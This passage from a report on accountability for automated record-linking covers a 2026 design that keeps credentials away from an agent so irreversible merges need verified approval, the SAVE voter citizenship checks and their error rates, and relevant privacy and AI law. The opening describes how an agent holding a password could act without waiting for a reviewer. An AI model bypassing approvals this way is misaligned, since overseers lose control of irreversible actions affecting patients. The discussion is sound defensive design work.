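An approval protects patients only if the agent does exactly what the reviewer approved. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reviewer often approves a change in one program while the agent holds the password to make it in another, so the agent can act without waiting for approval. A log entry that records only that the reviewer approved the change also doesn't show which version they saw.

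In their design, the agent never has the password. Only a separate program, called a commit adapter, can carry out the irreversible action. Before it does, it looks up the decision in a ledger, which is a log that software can add to but not edit. It then checks four conditions:

- The steps that led to the action included the required approval.
- The decision was made under the rules, and with the ledger entries, that were in force when the process began.
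- The item about to go through is identical to the approved one.
- If the approval reuses an earlier decision or comes from an automatic rule, the reuse or the rule is valid.

For the third check, the adapter compares hashes, which are short codes computed from an item's contents. If a reviewer approves a merge of two records and another program adds a third record to the cluster overnight, the cluster's hash no longer matches that of the approved version, so the adapter refuses the merge.

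Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of this design, though not on record matching or in a working system. Their checker correctly classified 999 artificial plans, accepting the sound ones and rejecting those in which an approval was missing, of the wrong kind or absent from some paths. They also rebuilt the records of 271,035 past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions. In all 252,386 cases where the data included the item under review, the rebuilt item matched the original.

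They also found that reusing an earlier approval when the recorded details were the same let the system skip 0.9% of code reviews and 16.8% of translation reviews. Reuse would probably save little in the registers, where few pairs of records are exactly alike.

Automatic rules were riskier. One rule let short, low-risk translations skip review if they passed checks on terminology, length and structure. It avoided another 8.2% of translation reviews, but in about 63% of those cases the outcome differed from the human reviewer's decision. These differences weren't necessarily errors. Some were changes to awkward wording or word order, which the checks didn't cover. A record-matching rule that skipped review whenever birth date and address agreed would fail in much the same way with twins, who can share both.

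The design would be a good way to release the agent's links, but it can't verify that the reviewer was right or undo an action that has gone through. It also depends on the agent having no other route to the password, which wasn't tested. And it allows only one decision-maker per approval, so an agency that wanted two people to approve risky merges would have to extend it.

### A citizenship check on voter rolls

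Even if the agency can undo an error, the person affected needs to find out about it and be able to contest it. Voters in the United States have faced this problem with Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a federal service that government offices use to check whether someone is a citizen. SAVE is a data-matching system, not an AI agent, but an agent's links could lead to the same kinds of mistakes.

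The government created SAVE in 1987 for offices that grant benefits. Election offices rarely used it because they had to pay for each search, check one person at a time and supply an immigration number they seldom had. In 2025 the government removed the fees, allowed bulk searches and let offices search by Social Security number. By October 2026, 101 election offices in 29 states had signed up (Friedman and Orey, 2026, *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*).

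The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) describes how SAVE checks voters' citizenship. An official uploads a spreadsheet with each voter's name, birth date and either a full or partial Social Security number or an immigration number. SAVE compares these with Social Security records, which include a citizenship code. If the records show the voter is a citizen, the check ends.

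If the details match but the records don't confirm citizenship, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems if an immigration number is available, and an analyst reviews any case that is still unresolved. The district court's opinion in the same case explains that the automated search stops if there is no immigration number. The election office must then supply the number or ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

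The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court in September 2026 that, since May 2025, SAVE had confirmed more than 65 million voters in 26 states as citizens and flagged 28,635 as possible noncitizens. In December, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, published the first systematic study of the results. It found that SAVE had flagged only 0.018% of the voters it checked, but that 22% of those flagged were citizens (Stella, 2026, *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*). In Texas, which had checked 18 million voters by September 2026, citizens also made up over a fifth of those flagged.

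The 22% is a share of the people SAVE flagged. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that the figure comes from four jurisdictions with detailed data, but mistakenly describes it as a share of American voters. Of all the voters checked, SAVE wrongly flagged roughly one in 25,000.

The think tank concluded that SAVE is useful as a first screen but performs poorly as the only test of citizenship. If an office removed everyone SAVE flagged, it would remove 22 citizens for every 78 noncitizens. That makes sense only if wrongly removing a citizen is less than about 3.5 times as bad as leaving a noncitizen on the roll. Most people would probably consider taking away someone's vote much worse than that, especially since noncitizens on the rolls very rarely vote.

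Local results can be far worse than the average. The Washington Times (2026) reports that SAVE flagged 97 people in Travis County, Texas, but the state had already verified the citizenship of 65 of them. A search of the state's own files would have cleared those 65 people without the need to send them letters.

### Right person, outdated record

In most of these errors, SAVE seems to have found the right person's record, but the record was out of date. The Social Security office may still list someone as a noncitizen because they were one when they got their number. People who later become citizens don't have to tell the office until they need a replacement card or claim a benefit.

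The agency that runs SAVE gave similar explanations for the errors its staff make in manual checks. The Washington Times reports that the most common cases involve people born abroad as citizens who never got an official record of it, and children who became citizens through a parent but never updated their records.

False matches are probably much rarer in SAVE than when matching on name and birth date alone, because SAVE also compares at least part of an identity number. In the voter file that Goel and colleagues studied, about 740,000 pairs of different people shared a name and birth date. If the last four digits of Social Security numbers were random, only about 74 of those pairs would share them too. SAVE searches a larger file, and clerks mistype numbers, so it will still match some records that belong to different people.

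| What went wrong | Example | Would a better matcher help? |
|---|---|---|
| False match | SAVE finds a stranger's record | Yes |
| Missed match | SAVE finds no record because the voter changed her surname | Yes |
| Correct match to an outdated record | The voter became a citizen after getting a Social Security number | No, someone must update the record |
| Correct match, wrong action | An official cancels the registration that a voter still uses | No, the office must change its rule |

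The registers can have the same problem. An agent may correctly link a patient's two records but carry over an allergy that a doctor ruled out years ago. Raising the match threshold would not fix that error, so the agency's complaint form should let people say "this is my record, but it is wrong" as well as "this is not my record".

### Notice, proof and the government's defence

When SAVE can't confirm that a voter is a citizen, the standard agreement requires states to seek more evidence. They must also give notice and a hearing, or whatever other process the law provides, before removing anyone from the roll. An official fact sheet quoted in ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026) told states to take extra steps for any response other than "United States Citizen".

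But notice works only if people receive the letter and respond. The League of Women Voters, one of the groups that sued the government, identified four members in Texas whom the state had asked for proof of citizenship. All four were citizens who had been born abroad and hadn't updated their Social Security records. Two sent proof and stayed registered, but Texas cancelled the registrations of the two who didn't.

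This may be one reason the Bipartisan Policy Center thinks the true share of citizens is higher than 22%. Suppose 30 of every 100 people flagged are citizens, but only 22 send proof. The election office would record an error rate of 22%, and eight of the 78 people it removed would be citizens.

The government's main defence is that the states, not SAVE, cause any harm. The Department of Justice argues that SAVE only reports whether federal records can confirm citizenship, and never definitively states that someone isn't a citizen. This isn't entirely convincing, because the district court lists "Lawful Permanent Resident" among the possible responses, and an election clerk would naturally take that to mean "not a citizen".

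The department also argues that the 2025 changes let SAVE confirm more citizens than before, and that no court has found they made it less accurate. This is a fair point about each search. But election offices rarely used the old version, and a more accurate system can still flag more citizens in total if offices use it on 65 million voters.

Another argument is that the groups had identified only four affected members, all in one state, out of 59.7 million voter checks. That count is a poor measure of how many voters were affected, because it includes only members of the groups that sued. If 22% of the 28,635 people flagged were citizens, SAVE wrongly flagged about 6,300.

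The courts have disagreed about whether the expanded system is legal. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., blocked it in June 2026, finding that it broke privacy and Social Security law. In July a Florida court ordered the government to restore access for four states. Friedman and Orey report that the Supreme Court let the expanded system resume on September 25. The government had asked only for permission to use it during the appeal, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the system is legal.

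### What the law requires

In the United States, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 sets safeguards for some kinds of record matching. Federal agencies need a written agreement before they share records for a matching programme. Before an agency cuts or refuses a benefit because of a match, it must independently verify the information, tell the person what it found and explain how to contest it. It must then wait until the programme's response period ends, or 30 days if the programme has none.

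The exceptions for benefits are fairly narrow. An agency can skip independent verification if its data integrity board decides the information covers only identity and the amount of federal benefits paid, and is very likely to be accurate. It can also act before the waiting period ends if there is a significant threat to public health or safety. But the Act exempts many matches made for statistics, tax and law enforcement. It also defines matching programmes mainly in terms of federal benefits and payrolls, so its notice rule probably doesn't cover checks on voter rolls. Voters would then have to rely on the SAVE agreement, state law and other federal protections.

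The Privacy Act of 1974 also lets citizens and permanent residents ask a federal agency to correct its record of them, and sue if it refuses. The Department of Justice argues that for most other violations, the Act allows only individuals to sue, and only for damages when the violation was intentional or wilful. On that reading, a voter could use the Act to get an outdated record corrected but not to stop the matching.

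The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people broader rights. Anyone can have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. People can ask it to restrict use of the data while it checks their accuracy. It must also tell everyone who received the data about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An agency can't easily do this if it doesn't record who received each link.

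The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, and it sets stricter conditions for health data. The rule can apply even when a person approves the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. Producing a match score could also count as one if a benefits office almost always followed it.

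The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. Systems that decide who can receive public benefits or health care are generally high-risk. But the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, and its introductory text gives detecting duplicate applications as an example. An agency might therefore argue that its matching agent is exempt, although the exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people.

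These rules are changing. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them and rewording the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The United Kingdom, whose law would cover registers of NHS patients, kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In 2025 it relaxed the rule on automated decisions but kept tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. An agency should check the current text before relying on any of these rules.

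### Why complaints miss most errors

A right to correct records helps only people who know that something is wrong. A voter who gets a letter about her citizenship knows, but a patient whose records weren't linked when they should have been usually doesn't.

Complaints can therefore be a very poor guide to which errors are most common. Suppose people complain about 10% of false matches and 0.5% of missed ones. With 10,000 false matches and 60,000 missed ones, the agency would receive 1,000 complaints about false matches and 300 about missed ones. Missed matches would be six times as common as false ones but lead to less than a third as many complaints. If staff responded by raising the match threshold, they would cause more missed matches, which people rarely report.

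The agency can make missed matches easier to notice by showing patients a list of the registrations it has linked to them. Each entry could give the year and the hospital but no medical details, because a false link would expose those details to the wrong patient. Patients could report that a registration is missing or isn't theirs. People without a fixed address or internet access would be less likely to respond, so staff would also need to keep checking random records.

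The specification treats a false match as ten times as bad as a missed one, so while staff investigate a reported false link, they should keep it only if it is at least 91% likely to be right. A plausible complaint will often lower the probability below that. Staff should then suspend the link at once, but tell doctors that the patient may have another record, in case it lists an allergy. Someone other than the original reviewer should make the final decision, and the patient shouldn't have to find documents that the agency already holds.

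### Who answers for an agent's merge

The agency should answer for the agent's merges, because it chose to use the agent and released the links. The agent can't apologise, pay compensation or correct a pharmacy's records. Within the agency, the head of records is responsible for the instructions and the cut-offs. A reviewer is responsible for a decision only if the screen showed enough evidence to make it properly. The agency may have a claim against a software supplier whose product didn't work as promised, but patients shouldn't have to wait for the two to settle it.

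SAVE shows how responsibility can become unclear when several offices are involved. The federal government says that the states decide whom to remove, but the states rely on records that only federal offices can correct, so a voter may have to deal with both. Under the GDPR, if two organisations jointly decide how and why to use personal data, a person can exercise their rights against either one. The agency and the hospitals could agree to follow the same rule, so that whichever office a patient contacts has to get the error corrected everywhere.

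To explain how Ella's records got into Emma's chart, the agency needs to know what the agent proposed, which evidence and rules it used, what the reviewer saw, who released the batch and who received it. Most of this is in the link record described earlier. The log should also store the reviewer's screen, or enough data to rebuild it, because the registers may change later. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log.

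If a language model helped make the decision, the log should include the exact prompt and answer, because the model may answer differently if asked again or the provider may have withdrawn it. Staff shouldn't treat the model's explanation as the reason for the match, because Teofili and colleagues found such explanations unreliable. The stored records, scores and rules are better evidence of what happened.
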